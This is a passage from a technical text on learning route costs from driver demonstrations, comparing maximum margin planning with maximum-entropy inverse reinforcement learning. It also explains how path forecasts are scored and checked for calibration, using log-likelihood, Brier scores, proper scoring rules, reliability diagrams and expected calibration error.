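They also proved a guarantee for a planner that learns from one trip after another. If some set of weights $w^*$ satisfies every margin, the total planning error over $n$ trips is at most $\lVert w^*\rVert\sqrt{n(1+\ln n)}$, provided the features are bounded and $\lambda$ is chosen appropriately. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the map, and the average error it allows per trip falls about sevenfold between 100 trips and 10,000. The condition on $w^*$ is demanding because no such $w^*$ exists if any two drivers choose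 different routes for the same trip.

In the first experiments, one example path on a satellite image was enough to teach a planner to keep to the road in a different region, and another example taught it to stay hidden among trees. A classifier trained to choose each next move directly was right 70% to 85% of the time, but its errors accumulated and produced poor paths.

Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road vehicle, used later versions of the method with more flexible cost functions. On an area of about 60 square kilometres, a map of learned costs gave an average path error of 0.551 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.675 for a map that engineers tuned by hand. A team member who had not worked on either map drew the test paths. Crusher later drove more than 600 kilometres in official tests with learned maps. These results are good evidence that MMP and its descendants produce useful plans.

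### A single plan as a forecast

A single plan, treated as a forecast, gives its own path probability 1 and every other path probability 0. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so a model that predicts 99 of 100 held-out trips exactly and misses the last has an average log-likelihood of minus infinity, the same as a model that misses all 100.

With real drivers this happens almost immediately. In the Pittsburgh taxi test, MMP's route covered at least 90% of the driver's distance on fewer than half of the trips, and Ziebart and colleagues entered "N/A" for its log probability. A forecaster could reserve 5% of the probability for other paths, but would still have to divide it among millions of them. The plan provides no basis for doing so, but the learned costs rank every path, so the obvious repair is to turn those costs into probabilities.

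### Adding a temperature afterwards

The repair takes the costs from MMP and applies the MaxEnt formula with a temperature $T$:

$$P(\zeta) \;=\; \frac{e^{-c(\zeta)/T}}{\sum_{\zeta'} e^{-c(\zeta')/T}}$$

The researcher then picks the $T$ that gives the highest likelihood on a validation set of trips used neither for training nor for the final test. Platt scaling is a similar procedure for the support vector machine, a classifier that also learns by margins. It fits an S-shaped curve that converts the classifier's scores into probabilities. The parallel is close because MMP reduces to a support vector machine when there are only two options, as Ratliff and colleagues note in *Learning to Search*.

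The result is a proper density, and fitting the temperature removes the effect of the costs' arbitrary scale. Suppose a programmer measures margins in hundreds of metres instead of kilometres, so that every margin is ten times larger. With $\lambda$ adjusted to match, every cost is ten times larger too, and the best routes stay the same. Without a temperature, the probability of a route that originally cost 1 less than its only rival would jump from 73.1% to 99.995%, even though the drivers' behaviour had not changed. Fitting a temperature prevents this, because the best $T$ would also be ten times larger and the forecast would stay the same.

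The repair requires the sum over paths that MMP avoids computing, and margin training does not guarantee that this sum is finite. For example, on a network with three possible moves from every segment and a cost of 1 per segment, the sum is finite only if $T$ is below about 0.91.

A harder problem is that the gaps between costs may not reflect how often people choose each route. Consider a trip with two possible routes, a margin of 1, and a share $p$ of drivers on the more popular route. Let $d$ be the extra cost of the other route. For $d$ between 0 and 1, drivers on the popular route have a slack of $1-d$ and the rest have a slack of $1+d$, so the average is

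$$p(1-d) + (1-p)(1+d) \;=\; 1 - (2p-1)\,d$$

If $p$ is more than half, this falls until $d = 1$, and a larger gap doesn't reduce it further. MMP therefore learns a gap of 1 whether 60% or 95% of drivers prefer the popular route. MaxEnt learns a gap of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0.41 at 60% and 2.94 at 95%.

Squaring the slack, as the 2006 experiments did, makes large misses count for more, and the same calculation changes the gap to $2p-1$. The table shows both forms of the slack for two equally common trips with separate features, without the penalty on large weights. The same temperature must be used for both trips.

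| Drivers on the popular route | Gap with plain slack | Forecast after fitting $T$ | Gap with squared slack | Forecast after fitting $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 77.5% | 0.2 | 65% |
| 95% | 1 | 77.5% | 0.9 | 94% |

With plain slack, the repaired forecast for the first trip has an average log-likelihood of −0.750, worse than the −0.693 of a coin toss. The repair works well with squared slack. A heavy penalty on large weights would also restore some difference between the gaps under plain slack, but their sizes would then depend partly on $\lambda$.

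Neither version works when no route has a majority of the drivers. Suppose every pair of routes has the same margin of 1 and the features allow any combination of route costs. Let $p$ be the share of drivers who take the cheapest route, and let $g$ be the gap between its cost and the next lowest. The average slack is then at least $1 + (1-2p)\,g$. When $p$ is below one half, any gap raises the average slack above 1, its value when all routes cost the same, so the best solution gives the same cost to every route that anyone takes. Squaring the slack doesn't change this.

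On the map from the student survey, MMP would then give the favourite route, which had 38% of the votes, the same cost as a route that one student chose. The two routes would get equal probability at any temperature. The margin requirement was meant to rule out the all-zero reward, but once slack is allowed, equal costs can be the best solution. Real routes overlap, which makes their margins unequal, so the effect on a real network would be less extreme.

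A researcher who reports a likelihood for MMP with a fitted temperature is therefore scoring a combined model. Margin training supplies the ranking of the paths and the gaps between them, and the exponential formula and the temperature turn those gaps into probabilities. A poor score could come from either part.

### How planning cost relates to likelihood

Two of MMP's developers later worked with Ziebart on a model that they trained by likelihood. *Inverse Optimal Heuristic Control for Imitation Learning* (Ratliff, Ziebart and colleagues, 2009) derives an exact relation between the likelihood of a path and the difference between its cost and that of the best path. It uses the action-based model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{-Q(s,a)}$. Here $Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + J(s')$ is the cost of the action plus the lowest cost $J$ from the next state to the destination.

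The negative log-likelihood of a path with actions $a_t$ in states $s_t$ is

$$-\log P(\zeta) \;=\; \sum_t \Big[\, Q(s_t,a_t) + \log\sum_a e^{-Q(s_t,a)} \Big]$$

Adding and subtracting $J(s_t)$ in each term splits the sum in two. The first part is $\sum_t [\,c(s_t,a_t) + J(s_{t+1}) - J(s_t)\,]$. The values of $J$ cancel from one step to the next, leaving the cost of the path minus the lowest possible cost from the start. The result is

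$$-\log P(\zeta) \;=\; \Big[c(\zeta) - \min_{\zeta'} c(\zeta')\Big] \;+\; \sum_t \Delta_t, \qquad \Delta_t = J(s_t) + \log\sum_a e^{-Q(s_t,a)}$$

The bracket is called the perceptron term, after an older learning algorithm, and it equals MMP's slack with all the margins set to zero. Each $\Delta_t$ is the difference between the ordinary minimum over the actions and a soft minimum, which takes every action into account. It is close to 0 when one action has a much lower cost than the rest, and its maximum is the logarithm of the number of actions, reached when all actions have the same cost.

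With the original costs, Market Street's cost is 0.5 higher than the best route's. The soft-minimum gaps are 0.127 at home and 0.474 after the bridge. Adding all three gives 1.101, which corresponds to a probability of 33%, the same as in the action-based model.

Ratliff and colleagues used this result to show that the negative log-likelihood is nearly convex, since the perceptron term is convex and the gaps are bounded. The result also shows that a model can identify the best path correctly and still give it a low likelihood. Suppose a driver passes 50 junctions with three options each and follows the model's best route. The perceptron term is 0, but the gaps can add up to anything from almost 0 to $50\log 3 \approx 55$. One model can therefore give this route a probability near 1, while another with the same best route gives it a probability of about $e^{-55}$.

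The same paper includes a small test of training on the perceptron term alone and scoring the costs by likelihood. The test used ten varied example paths, made by hand, and described the terrain with 14 randomly placed features and a constant. As training continued, the likelihood improved to a best value and then got worse. Training on a different approximation, which replaces the ordinary minimum with the soft one along the demonstrated path, brought the likelihood close to that best value, though slightly short of it, and kept it there.

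This is close to a test of exponentiating margin-trained costs, but it had no margin and no fitted temperature. Some of the decline may have come from the overall scale of the costs, which a temperature could have corrected. The result still shows that continuing to reduce the perceptron term can make a forecast worse.

### Demonstrations that no cost function explains

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart and colleagues also argued that MMP has serious drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. They expected this to be common, because people make mistakes and planners leave out things that people respond to.

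Slack makes it possible for MMP to find informative weights when an expert's behaviour is not optimal, but doesn't guarantee it, as the example of routes without a majority shows. Gammelli and colleagues take a more favourable view in their textbook. They credit slack with letting MMP find informative weights in cases where an earlier margin method without slack can return all-zero weights.

*Learning to Search* describes a practical problem with imperfect demonstrations. Suppose a person steers wide of an obstacle and crosses 12 cells of grass where 10 would have been enough. The planner assigns every grass cell the same cost, so no positive cost can make the longer path optimal. Each update still lowers the cost of grass, because the person's path contains more of it than the planner's. The cost drifts towards zero, and the planner then cuts across grass in other places where people went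 round it.

Ratliff and colleagues found two remedies. One divides each path's feature counts by their overall size, so the update vanishes when both paths cross only one kind of terrain. The other compares the planner's path with the lowest-cost path inside a narrow corridor around the demonstration, which ignores small wobbles in the drawing. Both reduced the error on held-out paths, although the corridor stopped helping when it was too wide. The Crusher experiments used these remedies, so their results support the corrected method more than the original.

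An experiment with a simulated helicopter compared the methods more directly. In their 2010 paper on maximum causal entropy, Ziebart and colleagues added noise to the actions of a hovering controller to produce five imperfect flights of 100 time steps each. They learned costs from these flights with MMP and with maximum causal entropy, computed the best controller for each set of costs, and measured how well it flew under the true cost function, which they had written themselves.

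The controller based on MMP's costs performed poorly. According to the paper, this is because no cost function has an optimal trajectory with the same features as the noisy flights. The controller based on maximum causal entropy did better than the demonstrations. In theory, it should do at least as well, because the fitted random policy matches the average features of the flights, and therefore their true cost, and removing its randomness can't raise the expected cost in this setting.

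Both controllers were deterministic, so the difference came from the learned costs, not from whether a method outputs probabilities. The experiment covered only one task, with a quadratic true cost that suited the theory behind maximum causal entropy. It also measured how well the controllers flew, so it is evidence about control under noisy demonstrations, but it did not test how well either set of costs would have predicted the pilot's next move.

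## Log-likelihood as a score for predicted paths

To score a probabilistic model on a held-out trip, a researcher takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the path the person took. The score for a test set of $N$ trips is the average, called the held-out log-likelihood:

$$\bar L \;=\; \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(\zeta_i \mid \text{origin}_i, \text{destination}_i)$$

A probability can't exceed 1, so the average can't exceed 0, and it equals 0 only if the model gave every observed path probability 1. (Forecasts of continuous motion use densities, which can exceed 1.)

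On a road network, a path's probability is the product of the probabilities of its turns, so its log score is the sum of their log scores. Researchers can therefore also report the average log score per turn.

### Converting a score into a probability

Log scores are easier to interpret after exponentiation. Ziebart and colleagues report that MaxEnt had an average log-likelihood of −6.85 per path on taxi routes with a known origin and destination. Since $e^{-6.85} \approx 0.00106$, the geometric mean of the path probabilities was about 1 in 940. A few low probabilities can pull a geometric mean down a long way. For example, probabilities of 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 have a geometric mean of 1 in 100, but their ordinary average is about 1 in 20.

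Exponentiating the difference between two scores gives a ratio of probabilities. The action-based model averaged −7.91 on the same task, 1.06 below MaxEnt's −6.85, so MaxEnt assigned a typical path $e^{1.06} \approx 2.9$ times as much probability. Papers that use base-2 logarithms report scores in bits, and −6.85 is −9.9 bits.

A path consists of many decisions, so a probability of 1 in 940 isn't necessarily a poor forecast. When Ziebart and colleagues predicted single turns, their best model had an average log-likelihood of −0.201 over 55,725 decisions, a typical probability of 82% per turn. At that average, a path of thirty turns scores −6.03, or about 1 in 420. Random guessing averaged −0.781 per decision, which would give the same path a probability of about 1 in 15 billion.

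### Why the true probabilities score best

A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probabilities gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls propriety essential for evaluating forecasts.

The proof for the log score is short. Let $q$ be the true probabilities of the paths and $p$ the model's. The model's expected score is $\sum q \log p$. A model that states the true probabilities expects $\sum q \log q$, which is the entropy of people's choices with a minus sign. The shortfall is

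$$\sum_\zeta q(\zeta)\log q(\zeta) - \sum_\zeta q(\zeta)\log p(\zeta) \;=\; \sum_\zeta q(\zeta)\log\frac{q(\zeta)}{p(\zeta)} \;=\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$ to $p$. The logarithm of any positive number $x$ is at most $x - 1$, with equality only at $x = 1$. Applying this to $p/q$ gives

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) \;=\; \sum_\zeta q\log\frac{p}{q} \;\le\; \sum_\zeta q\Big(\frac{p}{q}-1\Big) \;\le\; 1 - 1 \;=\; 0$$

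so the shortfall is never negative, and it is zero only when $p$ equals $q$ for every path.

Suppose a researcher holds out ten trips from the earlier example of three routes to work. Six drivers took River Road, three took Market Street and one took the ring road.

| Forecast | River Road | Market Street | Ring road | Average log score | Average probability of the route taken | Best route correct |
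|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 0.574 | 0.348 | 0.078 | −0.905 | 0.457 | 6 of 10 |
| Doubled costs | 0.721 | 0.265 | 0.013 | −1.027 | 0.514 | 6 of 10 |
| Observed shares | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | −0.898 | 0.460 | 6 of 10 |

The observed shares have an average log-likelihood of −0.898, the highest that any one set of probabilities can score on these ten trips. The original costs score 0.007 lower and the doubled costs 0.129 lower. These gaps are their Kullback–Leibler divergences from the observed shares. Giving each route a probability of one third would score −1.099, so doubling the costs loses more than half of the original costs' advantage over equal probabilities. Path match is the same for both sets of costs, so it does not detect this loss.

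Averaging the probabilities instead of their logarithms would rank the two sets of costs in the wrong order. That average is highest, at 0.6, for a forecast that everyone takes River Road. Gneiting and Raftery call it the linear score and tested it on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest. They multiplied the spread of each forecast by a common factor, much as a temperature spreads out predicted paths. The original spread was too narrow, and four proper scores were highest at factors between 1.62 and 2.41. The linear score was highest at 0.05, which puts almost all of each forecast's probability near a single value.

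### One observed path per trip is enough

A driver takes only one path on each trip, so nobody observes the distribution that the model is supposed to match. *Activity Forecasting* (Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues, 2012), a paper on predicting pedestrians' paths from video, describes a forecast's score against a single observed path as a proxy for its true accuracy.

Averaging over many trips makes log-likelihood a better proxy than it may seem. The expected shortfall on each trip is a divergence, which can't be negative, so the average shortfall is zero only if the model has the right probabilities for every trip. This holds even when no two trips share an origin and destination. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) states the general theorem that a score is strictly proper exactly when its expected average is best only for a model with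 the true distribution in almost every set of circumstances.

A researcher can't calculate the ceiling from single paths. In the ten-trip example, it came from the observed shares, but shares can't be estimated from a trip that occurs only once. An average of −6.85 therefore doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the model's errors and how much from the drivers' unpredictability. Subtracting one model's score from another's on the same trips cancels the unknown entropy, so the expected difference in scores equals the difference between the models' divergences from the true distribution.

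The difference also measures evidence. Over ten trips, 0.122 per trip adds up to 1.22, so the original costs make the observed trips $e^{1.22} \approx 3.4$ times as probable as the doubled costs do. Gneiting and Raftery point out that when neither model has parameters left to fit, this ratio is the Bayes factor, the standard Bayesian measure of how strongly data favour one model over another. A ratio of 3.4 is weak evidence. With ten trips, the standard error of the per-trip difference is about 0.2, and the difference would reach twice its standard error after roughly 100 trips with the same split.

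Luck can easily produce a winner. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) reports that he won his mathematics department's forecasting tournament for the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup by 0.002. By his rule of thumb, the margin should be about 0.02, and he concludes that he probably got lucky. Route data need even more caution because one driver's trips resemble each other, so the 7,403 test trips by 25 taxi drivers contain less information than 7,403 independent trips would.

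### Making two scores comparable

According to Gneiting and Raftery, scores can be compared directly only for "exactly the same set of situations". For paths, using the same trips is not enough to meet this condition.

Both models must again use the same set of allowed paths. If a researcher leaves the ring road out of that set, then drops the ring-road trip because the model can't score it, the average log-likelihood for the original costs rises from −0.905 to −0.641.

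The map must also have the same resolution. If a more detailed map shows a service road beside Market Street, and half of the Market Street drivers use it, the best possible score falls from −0.898 to −1.106. The drivers are just as predictable as before, but two paths that used to count as one now count separately.

Resolution matters even more for scores per decision. Some maps divide a road at points where the driver can only continue, and any model predicts these "decisions" perfectly. According to Ziebart and colleagues, such points made up 28% of the decisions in one earlier evaluation of turn prediction and 95% in another. They scored only intersections with more than one option, and their model's log-likelihood was −0.201 per decision. If 95% of the decisions had offered only one option, their model would have scored −0.010 and random guessing −0.039, both close to the perfect score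 of 0.

Information about the destination changes the task. A path determines its own destination, so

$$\log P(\text{path}) = \log P(\text{destination}) + \log P(\text{path} \mid \text{destination})$$

If a model has to infer the destination and assigns the right one a probability of 10%, it scores 2.30 lower on that trip than it would if given the destination. Extra information doesn't always improve the score, though. One of the simpler models that Ziebart and colleagues tested predicts a turn from past choices at the same junction. Its score fell from −0.322 to −0.551 per decision when they sorted those choices into 4 million destination areas instead of one, because most areas had too few past trips.

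The unit of averaging has to match too. Long trips have lower log scores because they involve more decisions, and they can dominate an average per path. Kitani and colleagues divide each path's score by its length to make paths of different lengths comparable, but the length depends on which path the person chose, so the resulting score is improper. Suppose people take a 10-step route and a 20-step route equally often. The correct forecast of 50% each has an expected score of −0.052 per step, while a forecast of 67% for the short route gets a better score of −0.048. Between two fixed points in a car park, alternative routes rarely differ much in length, so the distortion in the pedestrian results is probably small. A researcher can avoid it by dividing by a length fixed in advance, such as that of the shortest route between the endpoints, or by dividing the total score of the test set by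 its total number of decisions.

Finally, a comparison needs a stated rule for paths to which a model gives zero probability, since a single one makes the average log-likelihood minus infinity. Even a MaxEnt model can give a trip zero probability if the map lacks a road or the allowed paths don't include the trip. Dropping these trips favours the model that excludes the most. The usual remedy is to give every option some probability. Kitani and colleagues, for instance, add a constant to every action count in their simplest baseline.

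For whole paths, a researcher can mix the model's distribution $P$ with a broad backup distribution $u$ and use $(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon u$ as the forecast. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, this lowers the score of any trip by at most 0.01. If the model gives a path zero probability and $u$ gives it one in a million, the path scores −18.4 with $\varepsilon$ at 1% and −20.7 with $\varepsilon$ at 0.1%. The researcher should therefore treat $\varepsilon$ as part of the model and fit it on validation trips in the same way for every model.

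### When one trip decides the ranking

The ten-trip example also illustrates the most common complaint about the log score, which is that one improbable trip can decide the ranking. The doubled costs score better than the original costs on each River Road trip and worse on each Market Street trip. Over those nine trips, the doubled costs have the higher mean score, at −0.660 against −0.722. Including the one ring-road trip, which had a probability of 1.3% under the doubled costs, puts the original costs ahead.

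*Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) cites a similar criticism from 1998 by the economist Reinhard Selten, who objected that the log score has no lower bound and is sensitive to small changes in the forecast. Reducing a route's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million changes the forecast by less than 0.001, but lowers the score by another 6.9 if someone takes that route. This sensitivity appears in the air-pressure forecasts, where the log score gave the largest optimal spread of the four proper scores, 2.41. Gneiting and Raftery attribute this to cases where the original spread was close to zero. Similarly, when a temperature is fitted by log-likelihood, a few very improbable trips can flatten the forecast for all the others.

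The difference between giving a route a probability of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million matters more when the model has to cover more trips. Over 10,000 trips, the first probability implies about ten drivers on the route and the second implies almost none. A model that is badly wrong about rare routes should therefore get a worse score. If a ranking depends on one trip, the remedy is to collect more trips.

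Some researchers have considered trimmed means, which discard the worst scores before averaging, but trimming makes the score improper. If a researcher drops the worst of the ten trips, the true probabilities average −0.742 on the rest. A forecast of two thirds for River Road, one third for Market Street and zero for the ring road does better, averaging −0.637, because trimming removes the only trip that took the ring road.

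The objection is stronger when the outlier is an error in the data. If a GPS trace jumps to a parallel street, the recorded path may include a detour that nobody drove, and the score heavily penalizes the model for giving it a low probability. Mixing in a backup distribution limits this penalty. Publishing the spread of scores across trips also helps, because readers can then see whether a few trips produced the result.

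### The Brier score

The main alternative among proper scores is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened, counting the path taken as 1 and every other path as 0. With a minus sign, so that higher is better, the score when path $i$ occurs is

$$S(p, i) \;=\; 2p_i - \sum_j p_j^2 - 1$$

The quadratic score's expected shortfall is $\sum_j (p_j - q_j)^2$, so it is strictly proper too. On the ten trips, the original costs score an average of −0.543 and the doubled costs −0.563, against a best possible −0.540. The score can't fall below −2, which limits how much any single trip can lower the average. It can also score a single plan. A maximum margin planner that always predicts River Road gets 0 on six trips and −2 on four, averaging −0.8, which is worse than the −0.667 for equal thirds.

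The two scores can disagree about imperfect models, and Waghmare and Ziegel stress that such disagreements can persist with infinite data. For example, a forecast of 65% for River Road, 34.9% for Market Street and 0.1% for the ring road has a better Brier score than a forecast of one third for each route (−0.555 against −0.667), but a worse log score (−1.265 against −1.099). *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) observes that when two forecasts of a yes-or-no event miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions, their expected Brier scores are equal, but the less confident forecast has the higher expected log score. If 90% of drivers cross the bridge, a forecast of 85% therefore has a higher expected log score than a forecast of 95%.

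The Brier score also depends on how the model divides probability among paths that nobody took. In MacKay's example, one forecaster gives a football team a 50% chance to win, 30% to draw and 20% to lose, and another gives 55%, 45% and 0%. The team wins, and the first forecaster gets the better Brier score despite giving the win less probability. With more than two outcomes, the log score is essentially the only proper score that depends solely on the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, according to *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014).

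For MaxEnt, the sum of squared path probabilities in the Brier score equals $Z(2\theta)/Z(\theta)^2$, so computing it takes only a second backward pass with doubled rewards. A more serious problem is that the Brier score barely changes when all the probabilities are small. Raising the probability of the observed path from 1 in 940 to 1 in 94 improves the log score by 2.30, but adds only 0.02 to the $2p_i$ term of the Brier score. The log score is therefore better for whole paths, while the Brier score is more useful for events with a few possible outcomes, such as the next turn.

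### Near misses and errors that matter

Neither score rewards a model for predicting a route close to the real one, so a model that puts most of its probability on a route one block away can score the same as a model that puts it on a route across town. Gneiting and Raftery report a disagreement about whether this is a fault. The statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability near the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions, while atmospheric scientists proposed scores that take distance into account.

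For routes, a researcher can choose which event to score based on what the forecast is for. If a navigation app uses the forecast only to decide whether to warn a driver about an accident on the bridge, the researcher can score whether the driver crosses it, adding up the probabilities of all paths that do. The original costs give a 92.2% probability of crossing and an average log-likelihood of −0.328 on the ten trips, close to the best possible −0.325. The doubled costs give 98.7% and −0.445.

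Another option is to apply the Brier score to every road segment. The researcher squares the difference between the predicted probability that the driver uses the segment and the outcome (1 if the driver used it, 0 if not), multiplies by the segment's length, and adds up the results. A predicted route that is one block off then receives only a small penalty. The score is still proper, because sums of proper scores are proper, but it isn't strictly proper. If half the drivers take street A and then C, and the other half take B and then D, a model that gives probability one half each to A then D and B then C has the right probability for every segment but the wrong one for every path.

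Path match also gives credit for near misses, since it measures how much of the real route's distance the model's best route covers. But it isn't proper, even as a test of the model's most probable route. Suppose 40% of drivers take a ring road and 30% take each of two city routes. The city routes are equally long and share 80% of their distance with each other but none with the ring road. A model with the correct probabilities submits the ring road and averages a path match of 40%, while a model that wrongly ranks a city route first averages 54%. Path match suits a device that has to display one route, when a slightly wrong route does little harm. The device should then choose the route with the greatest expected overlap, and finding that route requires the probabilities.

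## Checking whether path predictions are calibrated

*Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) explains that a weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on many days is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of them. The same must hold for every other probability. A model can have a good log-likelihood without being calibrated, because the log score also improves when the model distinguishes one trip from another.

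Suppose drivers choose between a highway and a back road. Half of all trips happen at quiet times, when 90% of drivers take the highway, and half happen at rush hour, when 10% do. A model that always forecasts 50% is calibrated, since half of all trips use the highway, and it scores −0.693 per trip. A model that uses the time of day to forecast 90% at quiet times and 10% at rush hour is also calibrated, and scores −0.325. A model that uses the time of day but makes its forecasts too extreme, at 99% and 1%, is badly calibrated, yet it scores −0.470, well above the constant forecast.

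A proper score can be split to separate the two abilities. Let $q_p$ be how often the event happens on trips with forecast $p$, and let $\bar q$ be how often it happens overall. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{log score}] \;=\; -H(\bar q) \;+\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_p\,\|\,\bar q)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_p\,\|\,p)\big]$$

$H$ is entropy. The first term is the uncertainty in the drivers' choices, which no model can change. The second is resolution, which measures how strongly the forecasts separate trips with different frequencies, and the third is miscalibration. The formula holds because the expected score among trips with forecast $p$ is $-H(q_p) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_p\|p)$, and the average of $H(q_p)$ is lower than $H(\bar q)$ by the resolution.

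| Forecast | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | −0.693 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0 | −0.325 |
| 99% or 1% | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.144 | −0.470 |

The Brier score splits in the same way, with squared differences in place of the divergences. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are. Unlike resolution, it doesn't depend on what happened. The 99% and 1% forecasts are the sharpest of the three. The usual aim is to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. Safaei (2026) adopts this aim for pedestrians in *Probabilistic Pedestrian Forecasts from a Handheld Phone*.

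### Turning unique paths into repeatable events

Checking directly whether a path with a probability of 1 in 940 occurs at that rate would require thousands of trips between the same two points, but most pairs of endpoints appear only once or twice in the data. A researcher can instead check the predicted probabilities of events that many different trips have in common, such as the driver using a certain street, turning left at the next junction or ending the trip in a certain district.

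MaxEnt's backward and forward passes already compute the probability of each turn and the expected number of visits to each street. If nobody can use a street twice, the expected number of visits equals the probability of using it. If paths can loop, the probability is the expected number of visits divided by the expected number of visits to that street on a trip that starts there.

To draw a reliability diagram, the researcher sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots each bin's average forecast against the share of forecast events in that bin that happened. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. If the model is overconfident, the observed shares are less extreme than the forecasts.

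On the ten trips from the earlier example, drivers took the three routes 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The doubled costs give forecasts of 72%, 27% and 1%, which are all more extreme than the observed shares. The original costs give forecasts that are closer overall, at 57%, 35% and 8%. But ten trips are too few to tell whether either set of forecasts is calibrated, because the standard error of the 60% share is about 15 percentage points. If that share stayed at 60%, it would differ from the 72.1% forecast by two standard errors after about 55 trips, and from the 57.4% forecast after about 1,450. Passing a calibration test on a small sample is therefore weak evidence of calibration.

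*On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals* (2025) points out that reliability diagrams don't show how many forecasts are in each bin. A researcher should therefore print the counts or add error bars. Forecasts from one trip are related, since a driver who crosses a bridge must use the roads leading to it, and so the error bars should come from resampling whole trips, or whole drivers if each made many trips.

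### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number. It is the average gap between forecast and frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} \;=\; \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{frequency}_b - \text{average forecast}_b\,\big|$$

If we count each route on each trip as one event, the original costs have an ECE of 0.032 and the doubled costs have an ECE of 0.081. To judge these numbers, we need to know how large an ECE chance alone would produce. Suppose the true shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, and a model forecasts exactly those. Its average ECE would be about 0.10 on ten new trips, because the observed shares would vary by chance, and about 0.01 on 1,000 trips. ECE is biased upwards in small samples, so values from datasets of different sizes are not comparable. A fairer check is to simulate outcomes from the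 model's probabilities many times and see whether the real ECE is larger than the simulated ones.

The choice of bins also matters, because wide bins can hide errors. Suppose a bin contains equal numbers of 52% and 58% forecasts. The events forecast at 52% happen 62% of the time, and those forecast at 58% happen 48% of the time. The average forecast and the average frequency are both 55%, so the bin appears perfectly calibrated. Narrower bins would reveal the errors, but each would contain fewer forecasts, so its observed frequency would be noisier.

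A path model can also have a low ECE without predicting anything useful, because almost every street has almost no chance of being on a given trip. If a trip uses 100 of Pittsburgh's 300,000 road segments, a model that gives every segment a probability of zero has an ECE of about 0.0003. The test is more informative if it includes only events that were in real doubt, or uses bins with equal numbers of forecasts.

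*Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti, 2026) used ten equal-sized bins to test forecasts of whether a car on a German highway would change lanes within four seconds. The better model had an ECE of only 0.056 before any correction, but lane changes were much more common than forecast when it gave them a probability between 20% and 40%. A car that brakes only when the risk exceeds a threshold in that range would often brake too late.

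### Coverage and rank histograms

For positions on open ground, researchers usually test coverage. They draw the smallest region that contains, say, 90% of the forecast probability, then count how often the person ends up inside it. The same test works for a list of routes. Under both the original and the doubled costs, the smallest set with at least 90% of the probability is River Road and Market Street, and nine of the ten drivers took one of those two routes.

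An evaluation needs to report the size of the predicted region along with its coverage, because a region that includes the whole city always contains the driver. It also needs to check coverage at more than one level, since a model can be calibrated at 90% but not at 50%.

A rank histogram tests many levels at once. For each trip, the researcher draws nine paths from the model, computes a number for each path and the real trip, such as travel time, and records where the real trip ranks among the ten. If the model is calibrated, all ten ranks are equally likely. A U-shaped histogram means that the forecasts are too narrow, a hump in the middle means that they are too wide, and a slope means that they are biased. To test whole paths, the researcher can use each path's log-probability as the number.

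With 100 trips, each rank should occur about 10 times with a standard deviation of 3, so counts of 5 and 15 are not unusual. A flat histogram can also come from errors that cancel. If forecasts are too narrow in the city centre and too wide in the suburbs, the U-shaped histogram for the centre and the hump-shaped one for the suburbs may add up to something nearly flat.

### What MaxEnt training guarantees

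MaxEnt training matches the drivers' average feature counts, which ensures a limited kind of calibration. If crossing the bridge is a feature, the average forecast probability of crossing equals the share of training trips that crossed. If the model normalises over generated candidate paths, as in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the match holds only for averages over those candidates.

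The averages can match overall without matching in every context. In the highway example, if the only feature is whether a route uses the highway, MaxEnt forecasts 50% at all hours, and the averages match perfectly. If the researcher adds a feature for using the highway at rush hour, the averages have to match at both times of day, and the forecasts become 90% and 10%.

Even on the training data, a model that matches feature averages can be badly calibrated. Suppose the alternative to a direct route is one mile longer on half of all trips and three miles longer on the other half, and 80% of drivers take the direct route in both cases. With miles as the only feature, MaxEnt fits a reward weight of about −0.585 per mile. Real and predicted trips both average 0.4 extra miles, but the model gives the direct route a probability of 64% in the one-mile case and 85% in the three-mile case, instead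 of 80% in both. The error arises because the linear reward penalizes each extra mile equally, while these drivers take the longer route just as often when it adds three miles as when it adds one.

The model's average forecasts may not match what happens on new trips. If a street has its own feature and 2 of 10 training trips used that street, the model's average forecast will be 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

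### Repairing the probabilities

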